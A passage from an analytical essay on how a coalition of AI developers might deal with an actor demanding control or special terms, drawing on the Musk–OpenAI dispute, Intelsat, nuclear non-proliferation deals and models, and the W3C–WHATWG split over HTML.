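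A coalition looking for lessons in this dispute has sworn testimony and contemporary documents from both sides, but the court did not decide which side broke faith with the other. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that in 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust at all. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that she also dismissed his claim against Microsoft. Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal.

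### What the refusal preserved and what it cost

The founders achieved their stated aims by refusing. They kept one person from having formal control over OpenAI and its technology, and they kept OpenAI from becoming part of a car company.

OpenAI lost its main donor. At its launch in 2015, it had said that Musk was committed to giving as much as $1 billion eventually, and Brockman's notes record him saying that he had provided about 70% of the cash. Altman told the jury that Musk's departure raised questions about funding and that people wondered whether he would take revenge. A rival company took five years to appear and has since fallen behind, but OpenAI has also faced several lawsuits and, in 2025, an unsolicited $97 billion bid for control. In 2017 the parties had been discussing raising between $100 million and $1 billion initially, and the difference between those figures and the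 bid suggests how much the value of control can grow after someone promises to hand it back.

OpenAI still needed capital. It dropped a plan to sell a digital currency, which its safety staff had many concerns about, and by March 2018 Altman was working on shares with a capped return. A year later OpenAI set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Altman told Musk at the time that he was discussing an investment of several billion dollars. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and about $13 billion in total.

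Musk had distrusted Microsoft from early on. In 2016 it offered OpenAI $60 million of computing power for $10 million if the laboratory helped promote its products, and he wrote that the terms made him nauseous. Microsoft soon agreed to $50 million of computing power with no promotion, and either side could walk away. By the time of the later investments, OpenAI depended so heavily on Microsoft's data centres that it could not easily do so. Musk's lawyer told the jury that licences had given Microsoft control of much of OpenAI's intellectual property, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI had refused to let Musk run it, then accepted Microsoft's money on terms that were less sweeping but still restricted what it could do.

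Nobody can tell from this refusal how acceptance would have turned out. Musk might have let his share shrink within a few years, or kept control and dropped the nonprofit's aims. The others might have left, since Brockman's list of options in November 2017 included quitting to start something new. OpenAI might have moved faster with Musk's money, which would have been good or bad for safety depending on how he ran it. People also study this refusal because OpenAI became very valuable. If it had failed in 2019, as Musk expected, people might have remembered the same decision as founders throwing away their funding over a hypothetical danger.

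The founders' refusal is still fairly well justified by what they knew in September 2017. The actor wanted nearly irreversible control and would not put an end date in writing, and the founders could look for money elsewhere. A refusal would be harder to defend if the actor had offered a binding date or if there had been no other source of capital.

### Careful members can leave too

An actor that demands control is rarely the only one that could build a rival project. Seven former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements over OpenAI's direction, and the two companies now compete to build the most advanced AI. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

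Giving one company more control can drive another out of the coalition. Suppose the four companies in the earlier example gave the fifth a veto over the testing rules, and the most careful of the four left in disgust. The coalition would have kept one prospective rival but created another, and it would have lost the member most likely to resist when the fifth wanted shorter tests. The departing company might be a safer developer than the fifth, but its project would still be outside the rules. Before granting control, a coalition has to check the participation constraints of its existing members as well as the newcomer's.

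In its charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to help a rival, citing concern about a race that leaves no time for safety. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of when this might apply. Musk replied "Sounds fine" when OpenAI sent him the charter for comment in April 2018.

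If rivals believed OpenAI's pledge, they would feel less pressure to hurry. But OpenAI itself judges whether another project shares its values and how close it is to succeeding, and a company has a strong incentive to find fault with a competitor that is about to win. The pledge also requires OpenAI to give up control over whether to keep racing just when racing is worth most. In its draft announcement of its for-profit arm in 2019, OpenAI did tell investors that a merger might reduce their returns to nothing. Honouring the pledge would be much harder now that the company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

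### How the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat

A dominant member sometimes accepts less power. In August 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries set up Intelsat, a joint system of communications satellites. Members had votes in proportion to their investment. Comsat, a private company acting for the United States, had 61% of the votes, Western Europe had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them.

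The founding agreement guaranteed Comsat, the American member, a majority share. Newcomers could receive at most 17% in total, taken proportionally from existing members, so Comsat's share could fall from 61% to no less than about 50.6%. Comsat also managed the system. On important questions, though, a proposal needed 12.5 points more than the largest member's vote, which meant 73.5% at the start. Comsat and the three other non-European members had only 69.5%, so the Europeans could block a decision if they voted together, but they could not pass one without the Americans.

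The arrangement was explicitly temporary. The members were to negotiate a permanent one, meant to take effect by the start of 1970. They finished in 1971, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973. It tied each member's share to its use of the satellites and capped each member at 40% of the votes on the governing board. A proposal could pass with two-thirds of the votes and the support of at least four governors, or with the support of all but three governors regardless of their share. The United States could no longer block a decision alone if nearly everyone else wanted it. Comsat kept managing the system under contract for another six years before an international staff took over.

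The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat. An American company ran the organisation, and the Soviet Union would have had few votes because its international telephone traffic was small. In 1968 it and its allies proposed a separate system, Intersputnik. Nine countries signed the agreement in November 1971, and every member had one vote. Intersputnik remained much smaller than Intelsat, and the Soviet Union joined Intelsat in 1991.

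The Americans gave way for reasons that may not apply to AI. An international telephone call needs a ground station at the other end, so Comsat's satellites were of little use without the foreign governments that ran those stations. The other members kept that leverage however the votes were distributed. A company in control of a powerful AI model needs its partners much less once it has their research and chips. A second satellite network also did little harm to the first, so the West lost little by leaving the Soviet bloc out, whereas a rival AI project can endanger everybody.

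### Limits on control and how they fail

A coalition that decides to share control can still limit it, most simply by capping votes or profits. Intelsat's 40% cap on votes was useful, but a capped member can often get the other votes it needs from allies, especially ones that depend on it for money or chips. A cap can also be too high to matter. The first investors in OpenAI's for-profit company could earn up to 100 times what they put in, so a stake of $10 million could return $1 billion before the nonprofit received the excess. Asked in court whether capped profits were compatible with the nonprofit, Musk said it depended on how high the cap was, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). OpenAI expected to lower the multiple for later investors, but it removed the caps when it restructured in October 2025. As long as an organisation needs more money, investors can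 ask for such changes.

Supermajority rules stop a bare majority from rewriting a coalition's terms. They protect whatever terms exist when the rules begin, so they help only if those terms are good. Under Musk's all-but-one rule, a board that began under his control could have stayed that way. A coalition of AI companies could require three-quarters of the votes to weaken a safety rule but only a simple majority to strengthen one. Members would then argue about which changes count as weakening, such as whether replacing an eight-week test with a better four-week test does.

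An expiry date is a more direct way to enforce a promise of temporary control. It works best if control ends automatically unless the holder wins a vote to keep it. Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force until members agreed on new ones, so Comsat kept its majority for three years longer than planned. Control can instead end when a specified event occurs, but people may dispute whether it has happened. Musk testified that the for-profit arm was supposed to end once AGI had been "figured out", and OpenAI's founders would have had to persuade whoever was in charge that this had happened. The holder can also move staff, data or patents to another company it owns before its control ends, leaving little of value to hand back. A contract would have to restrict such transfers from the first day.

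Splitting powers means giving different decisions to different people, such as letting one body run the business and another, with no financial stake, halt a dangerous release. OpenAI tried this in 2019. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold shares in the new company, and only those without shares could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman over what a former director described in court as a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Most of the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, signed a letter asking for his return because, he testified, he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman was back in five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him, including Sutskever, left the board.

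The board had the legal right to decide but depended on other people for everything it was deciding about. Sutskever and Brockman had argued in 2017 that the ability to leave would lose its force as the company grew. Yet the staff's collective ability to leave had become strong enough to overturn a board decision, although they used it to restore a chief executive rather than restrain one. A coalition that gives a safety body the power to stop a project should also ensure it has money that the project cannot cut off, direct access to test results, and enough staff support for the work to continue after an unpopular decision.

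## Choosing between standard terms, a special deal and exclusion: nuclear weapons

A coalition that refuses to hand over control can still offer money, technology or protection. If it faces several potential rivals, it also has to decide whether to offer them all the same terms. Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have faced this choice since the 1960s. They have offered most states standard terms, made special deals with some and excluded a few.

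The main agreement on nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons. Every other member promises not to acquire any and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities. In return, members get easier access to peaceful nuclear technology.

### How large an offer has to be

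Verdier models the treaty as an offer from the nuclear powers, acting as one, to pairs of neighbours who fear each other. Building the weapons costs a state *c*. If only one neighbour arms, it gains *z*, which measures how intense their rivalry is, and the other loses *z*. If both arm, neither gains an advantage and each still pays *c*.

The nuclear powers pay *a* to a state that joins. They impose a penalty *d* on a state that stays out and a penalty *s* on a member they catch cheating. Suppose the neighbour has joined and is keeping the rules. A state then gets *a* by joining and complying, or *z* − *c* − *d* by staying out and arming, so the participation constraint is

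*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*

If the rivalry is worth 10, weapons cost 4 and the penalty for staying out is 2, the payment must be at least 4, whether or not the neighbour has armed.

A member that secretly arms escapes detection with probability *q*. It gains *z* − *c*, keeps the payment if it escapes and suffers *s* if it does not. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

*a* ≥ *z* − *c* + *qa* − (1 − *q*)*s*

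Collecting the terms in *a* gives the compliance constraint:

*a* ≥ (*z* − *c*)/(1 − *q*) − *s*

If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a payment of 4 gets the state to comply only if the penalty for cheating is at least 8. With a penalty of 3, the state would still join, but it would get 6.5 by cheating and only 4 by complying. If inspectors caught 80% of cheats, a penalty of 3.5 would be enough.

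Threatening outsiders saves money but makes cheating harder to prevent. Raising the penalty for staying out from 2 to 4 lowers the necessary payment from 4 to 2. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty for cheating must then rise from 8 to 10, because a member has less payment to lose. A coalition that pressures a reluctant actor into joining therefore needs better inspections or harsher penalties for cheating than one that pays the actor generously.

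### When the same terms for everyone cost too much

Suppose five states would join a treaty for payments of 1, 2, 3, 8 and 20. Each negotiation costs the founders 3, and each state's membership is worth 15 to them. A uniform treaty for the three cheapest states costs 12, because the founders pay each of them 3 and negotiate once. Three separate deals would cost 15, because the founders would pay the states 6 in total but negotiate three times.

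Under uniform terms, admitting the state that wants 8 would mean paying all four members 8, for a total of 35. A special deal with that state would add only 11 to the original 12. The state that wants 20 would cost 23 including the negotiation, which is more than its membership is worth, so the founders leave it out. If they have threatened outsiders with a penalty, they must also bear the cost of imposing it.

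Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, use the term "member surplus" for what founders give states beyond what they need to join when all states get the same terms. In the example, the two states that need the least receive a combined surplus of 3. The same problem helps explain why the nuclear powers did not promise military protection in the NPT. They would have had to protect many countries that were willing to join without it.

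Verdier assumes that the founders know what each state would demand in order to join. But a state that expects a special deal has a reason to exaggerate its difficulties. Thompson and Verdier cite Harstad's argument that states delay revealing what they want when terms are negotiable, and that uniform treatment removes the reason to delay. An AI coalition that adjusted its testing rules for each company could expect every applicant to say the standard rules were too hard to meet.

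### States that took each path

Sweden joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the standard terms. In 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could develop nuclear weapons quickly and easily. He said it had no wish to, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. The treaty also bound West Germany, which gave Sweden much of what it wanted.

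South Korea needed a special deal. In the 1970s it planned to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have let it separate plutonium for bombs from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor it was helping to build, and promised to keep its troops in South Korea. South Korea dropped the purchase. Verdier describes a similar episode in Taiwan in 1975–76.

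India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India would sign only if the nuclear powers disarmed, which they were unwilling to do. Verdier points out that disarming would also have weakened the promises of protection that kept other countries from building weapons. A coalition should check whether a concession to one actor would undo its deals with several others.

The nuclear powers did not punish these outsiders consistently. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States wanted good relations with Pakistan and India. President Carter exempted India from sanctions, and American military aid to Pakistan continued until 1990. The United States also kept bargaining with states it had excluded. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017) introduces research by Rabinowitz and Miller on how the United States pressed Israel, South Africa and Pakistan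 to conceal their weapons and refrain from testing or using them. Similarly, an AI coalition might persuade an excluded developer not to publish its most capable model, even if it could not stop the developer from building it.

### Evidence from who joined and when

Verdier tested the model on the dates when countries ratified the NPT, up to 2002. The data cover 157 countries, excluding the five recognised nuclear powers, and 151 of them ratified. Verdier used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how the characteristics of countries still outside the treaty affect the rate at which they join.

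| Characteristic | Change in the rate of joining |
|---|---|
| Long-running military rivalry with a neighbour | −41% |
| Defence guarantee from a superpower | +71% |
| Income per person one standard deviation above average | −35% |
| Population one standard deviation above average | −23% |
| Years 1977–91, when nuclear exporters stopped cooperating | −50% |

The results fit the model's main predictions. Countries joined the NPT more slowly if they had dangerous neighbours or could more easily afford weapons, and faster if a superpower protected them. However, the security variables had statistically significant effects only after Verdier controlled for membership of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries. Pact members joined more slowly despite the American guarantee, and Verdier had no ready explanation.

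The test also cannot show that states signed the NPT in return for a guarantee. The United States formed NATO, its alliance with Canada and Western Europe, about two decades before the NPT existed, and its allies may have joined the NPT for other reasons. Ratification also does not prove compliance. Verdier lists Libya, Iran, Iraq and North Korea as members that began cheating between 1977 and 1991.

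### Admitting France before it accepted the treaty

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with the help of Canadian and American technology. The United States then persuaded other exporters to coordinate their sales. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, the founders of the resulting Nuclear Suppliers Group included the Soviet Union and France, although France had not signed the NPT.

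France was too important an exporter to leave out. If the other exporters had adopted strict rules without France, their customers could have bought from France instead. In 1974 a French company had agreed to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan that could have produced 100 to 200 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, according to Biswas, enough for at least a dozen bombs. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) argues that competition between suppliers helps nuclear weapons spread because buyers can play suppliers off against one another.

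The State Department's *Exploratory Meeting of Nuclear Suppliers* (1975) records three assurances that Kissinger, the American secretary of state, gave the French ambassador in April 1975. The suppliers' group would decide by consensus, its decisions would not apply to past deals, and its meetings would be informal and confidential. The promise of consensus effectively gave France a veto.

The Americans had to give up their strictest proposals. The most important was "full-scope safeguards", which would have required a buyer to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, including those it built itself. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal* also describes two proposals that France had not accepted by September 1975: that suppliers help manage any enrichment or reprocessing plant they exported, and that buyers get suppliers' consent before reprocessing or altering weapons-usable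 material. The National Security Archive (2014) describes the resulting guidelines as a lowest common denominator. In 1977 France and West Germany still opposed full-scope safeguards, according to the State Department's *Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* (1977). The group then stopped meeting for 13 years and left its list of controlled exports unchanged throughout.

Biswas reports that France ended the Pakistani contract soon after joining the suppliers' group and abandoned other sensitive exports. Membership was probably not the only reason, since France also feared being implicated in India's test and was on better terms with the United States. According to NonPro Archive's *Pages 135-146 from FCO 177-95* (2023), France was ready to accept full-scope safeguards by May 1991 but was worried about its existing commitments to India and Pakistan. France joined the NPT in 1992, the year the suppliers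 made full-scope safeguards a general condition of nuclear exports.

The United States got some French restraint within a few years, but waited 17 years for the rule it wanted. The deal still looks reasonable if an excluded France would have completed the Pakistani plant. The wait might have been shorter if the consensus rule had included an expiry date, though France might then have refused to join.

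### Shutting India out and letting it trade again

India's exclusion from nuclear trade had many gaps at first. Some suppliers did not demand full-scope safeguards. In 1991, France still had a renewable contract to sell India nuclear fuel. The stricter rule of 1992 ended most legal nuclear trade with India.

India showed in 1974 that it could make a nuclear explosive, and by 1998 it had built weapons despite the restrictions. Exclusion may have slowed it, since it did not test again until that year, but its leaders also had political reasons to wait. Gheorghe finds that nuclear trade had contributed to the programme, so restrictions might have achieved more if they had come before the first test.

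There is better evidence that exclusion hurt India's power stations. In 2008 India agreed to let inspectors into the facilities it classed as civilian. Goldschmidt (2008) objected in testimony that the agreement depended on India's "reliable, uninterrupted and continuous access to fuel supplies" from companies in several nations. India is unlikely to have insisted on this condition if it already had plenty of fuel. A weapons programme needs far less uranium than a fleet of power stations, so exclusion may have harmed India without affecting its arsenal much.

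Later in 2008 the suppliers exempted India from the rule that a buyer must either belong to the NPT or accept full-scope safeguards. India kept its weapons and regained access to nuclear trade. South Korea had received extra protection and faced extra threats to make it accept the usual demand. The suppliers instead changed the demand for India, since opening its civilian facilities was a much smaller concession than disarming would have been.

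Goldschmidt thought the inspection agreement set a bad precedent. The inspection system relied on standard agreements, apart from the privileges of the five nuclear powers, but India had obtained special terms. The vague phrase "several nations" also let India decide when its fuel supply had become too unreliable for inspections to continue.

It is harder to tell whether the exemption weakened the wider system. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) found that the suppliers had lacked a clear purpose since 2008, and that some wanted to admit India as a member for reasons unrelated to export controls. This suggests that the exemption made it harder for the group to agree on its aims, but it does not show that any other country built weapons as a result. The Carnegie Endowment also noted that the number of countries able to supply controlled items was growing faster than the group's membership, which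 would have weakened the group even without the exemption.

### Paying a state not to build

The South Korean deal raises the question of why a state would keep a promise not to build weapons after being paid. In *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, Spaniel (2019) answers with a model in which the payments never end.

Suppose two states divide benefits worth 100 a year. The weaker state gets 30 now. With nuclear weapons it would get 50 but spend 8 a year on them, leaving it with 42. If the stronger state offers slightly more than 42, the weaker state prefers not to build them, and the stronger state keeps almost 58 instead of 50.

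Neither side needs a court to enforce this deal. If the stronger state stops paying, the weaker one builds and the stronger one ends up with 50. If the weaker state builds despite being paid, it spends 8 to raise its share by less than 8. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) points out that the cost of building has to be small enough to make the threat believable and large enough that both sides want to avoid it.

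The stronger state doesn't need to pay if weapons would cost the weaker state 25 a year, since building them would leave the weaker state with less than it has now. It also doesn't need to pay if weapons would shift the balance so far that it would rather attack than let the weaker state build them, because the weaker state then holds back to avoid an attack. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, Spaniel adds that a state can sometimes benefit from making its own nuclear option more expensive. If building were very cheap, the stronger state would save little by paying the weaker one not to build, and might attack instead.

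A deal can also fail because of timing. Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, considers a state that is safe from attack now but will not be later. It has to build nuclear weapons while it can, because nobody will offer it concessions once a threat of attack is enough to stop it. An AI coalition could create the same pressure by announcing that chip restrictions would begin in a year. A prospective rival would then have a strong reason to build immediately, even if it would have accepted long-term concessions instead.

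### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In October 1994, the United States tried to buy out North Korea's nuclear programme. North Korea had one small reactor that could make up to one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and was building two larger ones that would have raised the total to about 30. Under the Agreed Framework, it froze all three and promised to dismantle them eventually. In exchange, an American-led consortium would supply heavy fuel oil and build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material.

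Lawrence (2020), in *Normalization by Other Means*, argues that the two sides chose nuclear reactors over coal or oil plants, which would have been quicker and cheaper, because North Korea needed a promise that would last. Its plutonium programme was its only bargaining chip, and once it had dismantled it, the United States might lose interest in better relations. The new reactors would have tied the sides together for decades, because the builders would have sunk billions of dollars into them and North Korea would have needed foreign fuel and expertise.

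Each side's steps also depended on the other's. North Korea did not have to allow full inspections until the consortium had built a significant part of the first new reactor, and the consortium did not have to deliver that reactor's nuclear components until those inspections had taken place. North Korea would finish dismantling its old reactors only as the second new reactor neared completion.

The United States left most of the cost to South Korea and Japan. A lack of American funding delayed construction and the oil deliveries, and North Korea complained that the Americans were not committed. In 2002 the Bush administration accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The consortium stopped the oil and later the construction. North Korea restarted its small reactor, extracted plutonium from the used fuel, and tested a bomb in 2006.

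Spaniel's model fits part of the North Korean case. North Korea stopped producing plutonium while it was receiving oil and expecting reactors, and resumed when the arrangement collapsed. By then its own two larger reactors had decayed beyond repair, so it had lost more than 98% of the plutonium capacity it had been developing, a reduction few purely diplomatic efforts have matched.

But the basic model assumes everyone can see whether a state is building, and North Korea was hiding its enrichment work. Critics of the deal take this as proof that North Korea always meant to cheat. Defenders of the deal reply that the Americans also failed to deliver on time. Lawrence finds that North Korea's nuclear activities followed the progress of the reactor project, which suggests it was hedging against American withdrawal. This evidence cannot rule out that North Korea intended to cheat from the start.

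The Agreed Framework also differed from Spaniel's deal in that North Korea was supposed to give up much of its ability to build. In the model, the weaker state keeps that ability, so it can respond if the payments stop. Libya, which Duck of Minerva counts among the successful cases of paying a state not to build, gave up its weapons programme in 2003. Eight years later, NATO bombing helped rebels overthrow its leader. A prospective AI rival that agreed to hand over its chips and dismiss its researchers would have similar reasons to worry about how it would be treated afterwards.

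### Why enforcement needed both superpowers

Payments and penalties are both much less effective if another powerful state will supply whatever the coalition withholds. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the NPT could work widely only because the United States and the Soviet Union jointly coerced some states into complying, and that this coercion was feasible only because most other states complied voluntarily. They find support for their argument in data on how the superpowers reacted when states stayed out of the treaty or broke it.

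They think the superpowers began cooperating after seeing how nuclear weapons made their own allies harder to manage. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in his review for Maddux's forum, gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany. He also thinks cooperation became urgent for the United States once Soviet missiles could reach it. If he is right, rivals may need to feel directly threatened before they enforce rules together.

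Gheorghe's figures fit the idea that cooperation mattered. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. But the number may have fallen because the states most eager for weapons built them first. Gheorghe expects more states to acquire them as power spreads to more countries. Bell (2023) similarly argues that the United States will have to "pay more" for future deals. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that competition between the United States, China and Russia is weakening the whole system.

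In AI, the United States and China come closest to the superpowers' position. If one denied chips to a prospective rival and the other supplied them, the rival would lose less by staying out and could demand more for joining.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Inspectors can count nuclear material. Lawrence notes that light-water reactor fuel comes in separate assemblies, and that operators have to shut the reactor down to remove them, a shutdown that satellites can detect. But a trained AI model is a set of files, so a developer could surrender one copy and hide another, and no inspector could be sure of finding it.

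Computer chips are a closer match for uranium, since few companies can make the best ones and large data centres are hard to hide. But better software lets developers do more with the same chips, while a simple plutonium bomb still needs several kilograms of the metal. An AI coalition would therefore have to keep revising any limit based on computing power.

The NPT could also offer states reactors in return for giving up bombs, because inspectors can usually tell civilian use from weapons work. With AI, the product a company sells may be the same system the coalition fears. A deal that gives a prospective rival access to advanced models could therefore increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

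An AI company's reasons for refusing are different as well. South Korea feared an attack from the North, and American troops could reduce that fear. A company is more likely to fear losing customers to a competitor while it runs long safety tests. In Verdier's data, countries joined somewhat faster when their neighbours had already joined, although the evidence for this was weaker than the evidence that defence guarantees worked. An AI coalition might bring in some reluctant companies with few concessions by arranging for their closest competitors to sign on the same day.

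## Changing the rules for everyone to keep one participant: standards bodies and the landmine treaty

The suppliers who exempted India from their export rule in 2008 kept the rule for other buyers. A coalition can also keep a reluctant actor by loosening the rule for every member, but this usually gives up more safety. In the earlier example, four companies test each new model for eight weeks, and the fifth would stay if it had to test for only six. If the coalition makes an exception for the fifth, the five companies do a total of 38 weeks of testing on each generation of models. If it cuts the requirement to six weeks for everyone, they do 30. If it excludes the fifth, the other four do 32, and the fifth decides for itself how much to test.

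Weeks of testing are only a rough measure of safety, since the fifth company's model may need testing most. But an exception preserves more of the original rule than a general cut does. Exceptions are difficult, though, because the members may compete with one another. Sweden lost nothing when South Korea got the kind of tailored deal that Verdier describes, but the four companies would lose sales if the fifth could release every model two weeks sooner.

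### Whether more members mean weaker rules

Many scholars of international agreements believe that an agreement can have a broad membership or demanding rules, but not both. In 1998 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom concluded from this trade-off that a small group of committed states should start alone and admit others once they are willing to accept the group's rules. The European Community began with six countries partly because others in Western Europe wanted less integration.

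In their model, the members vote on a single policy for all of them. Suppose five companies would like tests of 10, 8, 6, 3 and 2 weeks. If all five vote by simple majority, the middle preference wins, so tests last six weeks. If the first three start alone, they choose eight weeks. If they admit the other two only after experience has persuaded those two to want, say, eight and seven weeks, the rule stays at eight. Requiring a two-thirds majority for changes would also keep it at eight, even if the last two joined while still wanting three and two weeks, because only three of the five members would vote for shorter tests.

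However, starting small takes time. The European Community admitted its first new members in 1973, some 15 years after it began, and an AI company outside the rules could build a dangerous model in much less time.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replies that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If two states agree to pollute a shared sea very little and a third wants to pollute more, a treaty can set a higher limit for the third alone. The third gains nothing if the other two raise their limits as well.

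Gilligan illustrates this with five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2. When all five sign, the fifth cuts its emissions to 1.34 and total pollution is 2.18. When the four exclude it, the fifth stays at 2 and the total is 3.47. The four together also emit more, 1.47 units instead of 0.84, because they will cut more when the fifth state gives them something in return.

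The fifth state would still rather stay out and benefit from the others' cuts. It signs only because the model requires every invited state to agree before a treaty takes effect, which Gilligan acknowledges as a limitation. A prospective rival that expects the coalition to go ahead anyway would need some other reason to join. In this example, a small payment would be enough. Joining leaves the fifth state worse off by 0.19 on the model's scale, while its membership makes the other four better off by about 9.9 combined, so they could win it over with roughly 2% of their gain if they had a way to transfer it.

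The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits gases that destroy the ozone layer, gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, and richer members later paid part of their costs. Because the treaty defined who qualified, a country could not get the extra years just by threatening to stay out. But the delay suited countries that could do little damage at first. The coalition is more likely to need immediate compliance from a powerful AI company that asks for special terms.

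The trade-off also seems to depend on when states join. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that a large group of states faces the trade-off when negotiating its first trade agreement, because their preferences differ more, but they expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* raises the opposite worry about the world trade system, where members decide by consensus, that an agreement that is demanding at first may become less able to promote cooperation as it gains members. A coalition that plans to grow should therefore settle how it will change its rules before admitting anyone who might block changes.

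Gilligan accepts that the trade-off is more likely where the purpose is to have one policy, as in a currency union. Safety tests do not need to be identical. A testing rule usually sets a minimum, so a company that prefers to test for ten weeks can still do so when the rule requires six, although its competitors' earlier releases will tempt it to stop sooner. Technical standards are more like a currency union, because a special version for one company would defeat their purpose.

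### How browser makers took over the web's main standard

A standards body has little power over a company that can sell its product without following the standard. If enough people use the product, other companies may have to copy it, making the standard irrelevant. The history of HTML, the language used to write web pages, is a clear example.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee founded in 1994, was responsible for HTML. By 2004 it wanted to replace HTML with a stricter language, XHTML, and a family of related formats. At a W3C workshop that June, the makers of the Opera and Mozilla browsers proposed improving HTML gradually instead, so that existing pages would keep working.

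About 60 people attended, according to W3C's summary (2004). They voted 19 to 0 for combining W3C's existing formats, mainly for mobile phones, and 23 to 2 for a group to study what web applications needed. The proposal by Opera's Ian Hickson to extend HTML lost 11 to 8, and a narrower version lost 14 to 8. The votes were not binding, but W3C said it did not intend to put any resources into the idea.

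W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions* collects the browser makers' reactions, which show how far apart the two sides were. Hickson noted that the only sustained spontaneous applause of the first day came when someone suggested dropping HTML and Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6 from future plans. All the browser makers present favoured some version of the losing proposal, but other members easily outnumbered them. Brendan Eich of Mozilla called a new web based on XHTML a dream that would not come true. Hickson wondered whether to do the work independently and submit it to a standards body later.

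Within days, people from Opera, Mozilla and Apple had started a rival group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG). It looked weak because Internet Explorer had more than 90% of users and Microsoft did not join. But Udell (2004) pointed out that Microsoft then saw web applications as a dead end and had stopped developing its browser. The group could therefore make progress while Internet Explorer stayed the same. It also planned its additions to work with existing pages, so website owners could adopt them without waiting for everyone to change browsers.

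W3C's own alternative, XHTML 2, turned out to be worse than its members had thought, because W3C could publish the standard but could not make browser companies build it. In October 2006 W3C announced that it would work with WHATWG on HTML, and the following year it took WHATWG's draft as the starting point for what became HTML5. According to Pulse 2.0's *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of HTML* (2019), W3C closed its XHTML 2 group in 2009, and it and WHATWG split the editing of HTML5 in 2012. Web developers then had two official versions that gradually diverged.

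The browser makers won the last dispute by refusing to cooperate. In April 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla opposed W3C's plan to approve a new version of the DOM, the standard that lets programs change a web page. W3C had hundreds of other members, but the new version did not go ahead, as *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards* reports. In May 2019 W3C and WHATWG agreed that WHATWG would maintain a single version each of HTML and the DOM, and that W3C would help with the work and formally endorse snapshots of it. A further agreement in 2021 covered more standards.

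The browser makers could develop HTML without W3C at any point, because they wrote the software that people used. Their departure gave the web a standard that fitted existing pages, probably years earlier than W3C would have produced one. It also led to 15 years of intermittent conflict and left four large companies in charge of HTML. Outsiders can still raise objections, but W3C's other members can no longer outvote the browser makers.

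W3C could have kept the browser makers in 2004 if its workshop had supported gradual improvements to HTML alongside the other two plans. This would have required little beyond staff time. By 2019, W3C had to give up control of the standard to reach an agreement. The better choice was harder to see in 2004, when some W3C members believed that browsers were on their way out.

An AI coalition should be careful about drawing the same conclusion. Working websites showed that the browser makers' proposal was practical. A company that leaves a safety agreement may also succeed commercially, but its sales would not show that its shorter tests were adequate, because an accident would mostly hurt other people.

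### Keeping Huawei in the room

The browser makers left W3C by choice, but in 2019 an American export rule threatened to force the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei out of other technical bodies, whether or not their members wanted it to go. One was the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a New York-based organisation that publishes engineering journals and writes standards, including the one behind Wi-Fi. That May, the US Commerce Department put Huawei on a list of companies that cannot receive most American technology without a licence.

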